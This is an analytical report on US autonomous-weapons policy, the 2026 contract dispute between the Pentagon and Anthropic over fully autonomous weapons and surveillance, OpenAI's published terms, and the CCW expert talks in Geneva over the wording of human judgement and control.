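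The US government explained its preference for "judgment" over "control" in a working paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018. It argued that control is only a means of ensuring that a weapon does what its commander and operator intend. An operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, if they approve by reflex whatever strike the system recommends. Automation can also help carry out a person's judgement, as when a guided missile corrects its course towards the target the pilot chose. The government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

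This is a good argument against measuring control by who presses the button, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support it. But a standard of "judgement", like one of "control", must specify what it applies to. The commander of the radar mission can judge the mission but not each strike. Whether that is enough depends on how the department defines "appropriate".

### Which weapons need senior approval

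Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. An approved weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved.

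The directive exempts four groups from these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, by striking objects;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by striking objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

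The Phalanx gun is in the second group, as is the Patriot when it protects a base from missiles. Their designers still have to meet the standard of human judgement and test the weapons.

A weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has chosen a particular formation of tanks as its target, but not if the operator has chosen only a model of tank. The Group of Governmental Experts drew a similar line in September 2026. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews use it in ways that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in front of its seeker.

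Some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", as Just Security pointed out in July 2026. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without specific approval. This rule protects people only if commanders obey it, because the weapon can operate autonomously with or without approval.

The policy also does not cover mines or cyber operations, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study of meaningful human control that used the light-bulb example, was a Pentagon official when the 2023 revision came out. He told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover early research or field experiments.

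The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need". The general standard of human judgement and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply, but the waiver would remove the step at which senior officials check both.

### Tests without a pass mark

The directive's testing rules apply whether or not a weapon needs senior approval. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After later software changes, they must check that its critical safety features still work. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval goes into service, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

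These duties address several problems with software updates and learning weapons, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. Whether a munition that mistakes 1% of civilian radars for military ones passes might therefore depend on what officials consider acceptable and where they expect commanders to use it.

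Testers also need money and authority. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the department's operational testing office by two-thirds. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven targeting system, warned, "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," according to PureSource News.

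### A rewrite due in September 2026

President Donald Trump has ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it. The department must then review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

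The department's 2023 text appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026. Trump's order neither keeps nor removes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for a policy that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fits the memorandum's general aims, including that military AI should be controllable.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". If the new directive applied that definition to each weapon in flight, a munition that nobody could recall would not meet it. Officials could also apply it to the whole programme, and fixing the software after a bad strike might then count as corrective action.

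### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic had long excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from its government contracts, according to the Free Press Journal. The company used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The department wanted both exclusions removed, and Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday in late February to agree, TechRadar reported.

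Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the department had threatened to remove the company from its systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to drop the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. A government could consistently believe that Claude is essential and that depending on an unwilling supplier is dangerous. But it could hardly carry out both threats in full, since one would drive Claude out of military supply chains and the other would compel Anthropic to provide it.

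Anthropic refused, and the administration cancelled its federal contracts and designated it a supply-chain risk. The company filed two lawsuits in response. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the ban on the company's products and one form of the designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the department could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

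Both rulings were interim and concerned the penalties. Neither court had to decide how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, or whether the department could choose suppliers based on whether they would accept its terms.

Trump's June memorandum then made the department's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Breaking Defense and Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, took this to cover companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum allowed one for Anthropic's Claude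 Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February and published part of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract also cites the 2023 directive's testing requirements.

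The second term resembles Anthropic's exclusion but is much narrower, because it bars a use only where some other rule already requires human control. The directive requires appropriate human judgement, which the US government has insisted since 2018 is not the same as control. General IHL does not explicitly require human control either. On a strict reading, the term might therefore forbid very little that the department was otherwise free to do.

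OpenAI relied on more than this clause. It said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software, and involve its own security-cleared staff. It also argued that the contract referred to existing laws and policies, so a weaker directive issued later would not loosen the terms. Supplying the models only through the cloud matters because a munition that had lost its radio link could not use a model running in a data centre. But a model in the cloud could still select targets and send them to a launcher while the connection held.

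The table applies each set of terms to three uses of an AI model.

| Use of the model | "Any lawful use" | OpenAI's published terms | Anthropic's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting targets for an officer to approve | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Not excluded |
| Picking which missiles a ship's gun fires at while a crew watches | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful, unless a rule requires more human control | Probably not excluded, since the crew can step in |
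| Choosing and striking mobile radars when nobody can intervene | Allowed if lawful | Barred only if law, regulation or policy requires human control | Excluded |

The three sets of terms differ most in the last row. None of them covers an officer who approves every suggestion after a glance, so Anthropic's exclusion would not have prevented the nominal approval that critics described in Gaza. The exclusion also applied only to Anthropic's models. A Harpy matches radar signals against its library without such a model, and the department can get models for other weapons elsewhere.

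### The case for the department

Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) describes the department's argument that it needed AI for "all lawful purposes" and that a private company could not define what those were. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and a court-martial can try an officer. A company's executives are not accountable in these ways for their views on warfare. If every supplier attached its own conditions, a commander using five models might have to follow five sets of rules, some of them stricter than anything Congress had approved.

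A supplier could also withdraw its product when it is most needed. If a ship's defences relied on a model, and the supplier disabled it during an attack because it believed the crew had broken the contract, people would die because of a commercial dispute. The memorandum's rule against disabling systems addresses this danger. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called it the memorandum's most striking provision. The rule also helps testers and legal reviewers, because once they have examined a model, the supplier can no longer alter it without the government knowing.

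This strongly supports letting public institutions write the general rules and keeping suppliers from interfering with systems already in use. It gives weaker support to requiring every supplier to agree in advance to every lawful use. If a company declines to sell its model for one purpose, the government can still buy another model, build its own or pass a law. The situation is different if only one company can provide something essential, or if all of them refuse together, because their terms would then become national policy without a vote.

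### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about engineering. Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the critical judgement that professional troops do. Anthropic said it had offered to work with the department on research to make these systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. The company gave a different reason for its other exclusion, mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated fundamental rights, according to a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie.

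The argument about weapons therefore treats human control as a means to an end. It would no longer hold if tests showed that a model could do the job reliably, and the offer of joint research suggests that Anthropic accepted this. The argument is also about particular models. Those of February 2026 are already out of date, so anyone relying on it now would need evidence about current models.

The department can reasonably reply that an attack with a weapon too unreliable to distinguish civilians from soldiers would already be unlawful, and that the directive requires rigorous testing. If the law and the directive work as intended, Anthropic's exclusion adds nothing in the cases where the company's concern is justified.

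But the reply assumes officials will have good information and set the threshold in the right place. The supplier may know more about how a model fails than anyone in the department, since it trained the model and ran the first tests. Makers of other equipment also specify the conditions in which their products are safe to use. A lawful-use clause gives the department the final decision even if the supplier believes the product will fail.

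Anthropic was also right that the law does not always require a person to be involved at the moment of a strike. Most states and lawyers accept that some autonomous attacks are lawful, and the directive provides a way to approve them. A supplier that wants a person involved in every strike therefore has to ask for that explicitly. Still, a company's exclusion is weak protection for the public, because the company could drop it at any time to win a contract.

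### What a lawful-use clause rules out, and who can check

A lawful-use clause rules out deliberate attacks on civilians, weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective, and attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It settles none of the questions that the law leaves open, including how large one attack may be, how long a commander's judgement remains valid, and how reliable a munition must be before a person need not check its targets.

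The "any lawful use" standard also leaves out policy, unless the contract includes it. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite without asking Congress. A strike that breached the directive might still be lawful under IHL, and a supplier that had agreed only to "any lawful use" would have no contractual ground for complaint.

Most of the people who can check whether a use is lawful work for the department. Its lawyers review weapons and advise commanders, and its senior officials approve new systems. Outsiders see little of this. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review or would have to. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

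A supplier may be able to see how its model is used if it runs the software itself, but much less if the department runs it on a classified network. This would also have been a problem for Anthropic's exclusion, because a contractual ban on autonomous weapons does little if the company cannot tell whether its customer is complying.

The department's office for overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Oliverio (2026) reported this finding in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The same audit found that the department had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI by April, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind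 Its Own Targets* (2026). The department had aimed to complete 76% of them, or about 49, by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

The plan covers all the department's AI, so these figures do not show that anyone skipped a test on a particular weapon. The GAO also found that the department counted completed tasks without measuring whether they made its AI more trustworthy. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always follow the department's guidelines closely.

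In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the policy's senior review into law. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and to intervene in or end an engagement. It would also require the department to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and to log failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft nonetheless supports autonomous weapons and urges the department to make the most of them.

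The requirement to be able to intervene would go well beyond the 2023 directive. If applied strictly, it would bar any munition without a working link from the radar mission, although the department might argue that choosing the area and time limit is enough supervision. The House Armed Services Committee's version would only require the department to update its own policy while considering many of the same issues. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

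The defence act for fiscal 2026, already in force, created a steering committee to shape the department's policy on advanced AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The committee's report, due in January 2027, may provide some more information, but the committee consists of the department's own leaders. The Senate's proposed records would be more useful to anyone investigating a particular strike, because they would show what the weapon had detected and why it had treated that object as a target.

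## What states have agreed about human judgement and control

Any text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) needs the consent of all 128 parties, so any one of them, including Russia, China, India and the United States, can block wording it opposes. The parties have still agreed on some wording about human control, mainly in a set of guiding principles from 2019, a report from 2023, and the report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted on 4 September 2026. None of these texts is legally binding.

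### The guiding principles and the 2023 report

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The principles do not require people to control a weapon's strikes, but people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and armed forces should operate them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

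A government could meet this standard almost entirely through the wider controls. People interact with the weapon during weapons reviews, training courses and launch orders, and the principles do not require any interaction after launch.

The 2023 report was more specific about operations. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it called on states to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and to train operators adequately. It also said that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. The limits on targets and operations bring control closer to the strike without requiring anyone to supervise it. The report did not specify how long or how large an operation could be.

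The text from the 2023 talks might have contained much more. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate recalled in March 2026 that the talks had run until one or two in the morning. The delegate said that tired negotiators were asked of each passage, "Can you live with it?", and ended up deleting almost everything.

### What happened to "context-appropriate" control

Later in 2023 the parties gave the experts the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the content of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Their Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a working draft called the rolling text and revised it after each round of talks.

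The November 2024 version would have prohibited systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under that rule, a weapon could be illegal because nobody had enough control over it, even if it never hit a civilian.

"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control can vary with the weapon and the setting. It replaced the campaigners' word "meaningful", and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) programme for the final session in 2026 listed a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The new term is no more precise than the old one. Governments could disagree about whether a weapon used on a busy coast needs a recall link or just a good map, and still all call their views context-appropriate.

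To clarify what delegations meant by human judgement and control, the Chair asked them in May 2025 whether people always need direct control when a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether they can exercise control earlier (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). Delegations were still debating the meaning of the phrase that September, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025).

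In the December 2025 draft, the Chair's team moved judgement and control from the part restating existing IHL to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) discusses this change. The move favoured states that want special rules, because a duty specific to autonomous weapons is harder for a government to dismiss than one that applies to every weapon, which it can treat as a reminder of what it already does.

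But the draft no longer banned systems without such control. Instead, judgement and control were "needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law. This could mean that no autonomous weapon can be used lawfully without human control, or that only as much control is required as the law already demands in each case, which for some missions might be none after launch.

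### The two layers of the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, dealt with both the use of a weapon and the rest of its life. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) The measures on use came closest to engagement-level control. States should:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets;
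- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- ensure that someone can deactivate the system in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
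- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The radar mission would meet most of these conditions, since the commander has set all the required limits and the munitions cannot change them. Because the draft says "and/or", a munition that disarms itself after six hours would not need a recall link. A critic of the mission would have to rely on the words "adequately anticipate and control" and on a separate clause that prohibited using a system if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The draft did not specify whether it is adequate to know only what kind of object the munitions will hit.

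The measures for the rest of the weapon's life cycle covered most of the wider controls on lawful use. Under these measures, states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and take steps against automation bias. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This would help to settle which software updates need a new review. The measures in a section on accountability included understandable interfaces and effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations.

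Nothing in the draft allowed a state to skip the measures on use because it had carried out the others. The draft was closer to the critics of the "wider loop" than to its defenders, since it treated a good weapons review and a six-hour limit as separate requirements. But nearly all the measures in both layers were things states "should" do. The measures for the weapon's life also applied "in addition to their legal obligations", which meant they were not legal obligations themselves. In its March 2026 statement *Box IV*, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asked the experts to delete those words because it wanted the measures to become binding.

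### What the experts cut in the final week

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of talks left, the Chair circulated a revised draft, according to a United Nations transcript. He had removed a paragraph under which, in the December version, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL, with an exception for training and countermeasures. Some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it is treaty language. The Chair thought "should" would be worse, since it might weaken duties that states already had. He could find no verb that everyone would accept, so he left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the draft.

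The next day the Chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline and still count as ending on time. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

Delegations made further cuts in those last hours. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. The numbering supports this. On 3 September the elements ran to at least paragraph 47. By the following evening paragraph 46 was in the report's recommendations, which come after the elements, so delegations must have deleted or merged at least two paragraphs in about a day.

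The table compares the December draft with the outcome. For the outcome, it relies on descriptions by Turkey shortly before adoption, by the Chair when he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week (in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), and by Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
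|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with international law, in particular IHL | "Control and human judgment" to comply with international law applicable in armed conflict |
| Systems that cannot comply with IHL | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Making and transferring such systems | States "shall refrain" | The Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
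| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | A provision kept, which Turkey reads as allowing autonomy within parameters a person has authorised |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", which Turkey reads as applying only as far as each state's own obligations go |
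| Understanding the weapon | States ensure that people understand its capabilities, limits and effects | States ensure that people can understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Accountability | Chain of command, training, interfaces and investigations | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept |

Human Rights Watch also lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses. These terms were added in 2026, after the December draft, and removed before the experts adopted the final report, so a comparison of the two versions would not show their removal. On 3 September the Chair was still trying to keep a paragraph containing disputed technical terms by explaining what each one meant in this context.

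One delegation argued, according to a United Nations transcript, that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. A commander who cannot predict how a munition will classify a fishing boat's radar can still formally exercise judgement, but that judgement will be poorly informed. The adopted report keeps the requirement for human judgement but does not name the properties a weapon needs for that judgement to be good. It partly makes up for this by requiring that people be able to understand the weapon's anticipated effects.

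The cuts affected the wider controls more than control at the moment of the strike. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely mainly on the wider controls, because many of them apply while engineers are designing and developing the weapon. The firmer wording on legal reviews helps, but only slightly if Turkey is right that it would not create a duty for states that have no existing duty to review their weapons.

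Human Rights Watch also objects that the report narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL. The Chair's summary had used a broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which he took from the CCW's preamble. According to a United Nations transcript, Panama argued during the talks that IHL is not the only branch of law that applies in armed conflict. The difference matters most for human rights law, which sets stricter limits on killing than IHL does.

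### "Judgement", "control" and the word "human"

The United States objects to the word "control" because someone can have control and still approve strikes by reflex. States that prefer "control" worry that a commander can exercise excellent judgement at launch and then be unable to affect what happens. The experts included both "judgement" and "control" in their text, which is sensible because neither word alone covers both problems.

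States then disagreed over where to put "human". In December the phrase was "human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally applies to both nouns. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts in September to make sure that it applied to both. But the Chair presented the adopted report using the words "control and human judgment", as Turkey had before him. Taken literally, this might allow software to provide the control, for example by keeping a munition inside its search area, while people provide only the judgement. Human Rights Watch reads the report as affirming that "human control and judgment" are required. A government that wants to rely more on automation may prefer the literal reading.

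A deeper disagreement is over whether human control is a requirement in its own right. Throughout the later drafts, and in the Chair's summary of the final report, the purpose of control and judgement is to ensure compliance with the law. Stop Killer Robots warned in its August 2026 briefing (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) that this focus on compliance puts the broader importance of meaningful human control at risk. It had also argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered that March, that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Panama called the paragraphs on control the heart of the discussion and the reason for creating the group.

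There is a good case for tying human control to the legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which at least give lawyers a standard to measure it against. A separate requirement would need its own measure of how much control is enough, and states have failed to agree on one since 2014. It might also force a navy to give a person a task at which people make more mistakes than the machine.

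But this approach leaves each government to decide whether its own methods are good enough. Suppose a government concludes that its radar munitions can operate unsupervised in a particular valley and still comply with IHL. If control is only a means of compliance, anyone who objects to the lack of control must first show that the government is wrong about the law or the facts, and the evidence is probably classified. Under the November 2024 wording, an objector could have pointed to the lack of control itself, although the two sides would still have argued about what was appropriate to the context.

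### What governments think they agreed to

Turkey stated its interpretation before the adoption, and the Chair promised to put it on record. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey understands the references to control and human judgement as neither creating a legal standard beyond existing IHL nor requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It reads the paragraph on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised. It also reads each "must" in the text as referring to the obligations a state already has, which matters because Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I.

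This is one government's reading, and it does not bind the others. Turkey is probably right that the report creates no new law, since a report by experts cannot do so. But few supporters of human control demand constant direct control in every phase, so Turkey was rejecting a stronger position than most of its opponents hold. Its statement did not directly address the harder question of whether people need to be able to intervene at some point after launch.

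Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods". If states decide this for themselves, Russia could meet the standard with a weapons review and a launch order, and other states would have no agreed basis for calling that insufficient. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said these weapons could significantly reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. It also praised the consensus and wanted the experts' group to continue as "a forum for discussions".

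Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the countries that weakened the final text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The American position in Geneva is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which leaves officials to decide how much judgement is appropriate.

China welcomed the report and supports developing rules within the CCW if the parties reach them by consensus. It has wanted any ban to be narrow, although its position sounds more favourable to regulation than Russia's. In its papers for the talks in 2018 and 2022, China described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The radar munitions do not learn, so they would fall outside that description even without a recall link.

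India has favoured the CCW over other forums and contributed a working paper to the 2025 talks. It voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has argued that a binding treaty would be premature.

Austria, which wants a treaty, accepted the report but called it "quite below our expectations". It argued that the agreed elements were a solid basis for negotiations, and that another mandate only for discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. It also warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The statements by Turkey and Russia suggest that states' approaches and interpretations already differ.

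In its August working paper, the ICRC urged states to preserve the draft elements as a baseline. According to a summary of the paper, the ICRC also wants any future treaty to include its proposed ban on targeting people and its proposed rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. That rule is much stricter than the December draft's "military objects", which could include civilian objects that soldiers are using. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on systems that target people.

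Despite these differences, Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, called the report "a significant diplomatic breakthrough" because the experts had agreed on the content of a possible instrument for the first time. A government can no longer argue that human judgement is irrelevant to autonomous weapons without contradicting a text it accepted, but it can still argue that its own judgement before launch is sufficient.

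### The General Assembly vote and the Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly over the year. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership, but a single objection can block a decision there.

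The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), dated 1 December, affirmed that the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law all apply to autonomous weapons. This is broader than what the experts could agree on nine months later. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on autonomous weapons again, a few weeks before the CCW's Review Conference. These votes record governments' positions, but the resolutions do not oblige any state to change its weapons.

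The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Two days later the ICRC appealed to states to "act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, Reuters reported, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

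The conference ended on 21 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal treaty negotiations. The parties instead agreed to spend two more years, until 2028, working "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

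The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because the parties are now supposed to produce an instrument, not only its elements. But they have left the instrument's legal status open, as they did in 2023, and kept the rule that allowed a few delegations to remove whole paragraphs in the final hours. If the instrument is a political declaration, the choice between "must" and "should" will matter much less than it did in September, because a state that ignored either would not be breaking a treaty.

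States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That treaty could restore the November 2024 ban on weapons without human control, or specify what kind of control people need after launch. Russia has called discussions in other forums counterproductive, and Turkey wants the work to stay in the CCW. A treaty without Russia and the United States would leave two of the largest military powers free to choose their own forms of control, but the states that joined would have a common standard for the weapons they buy.
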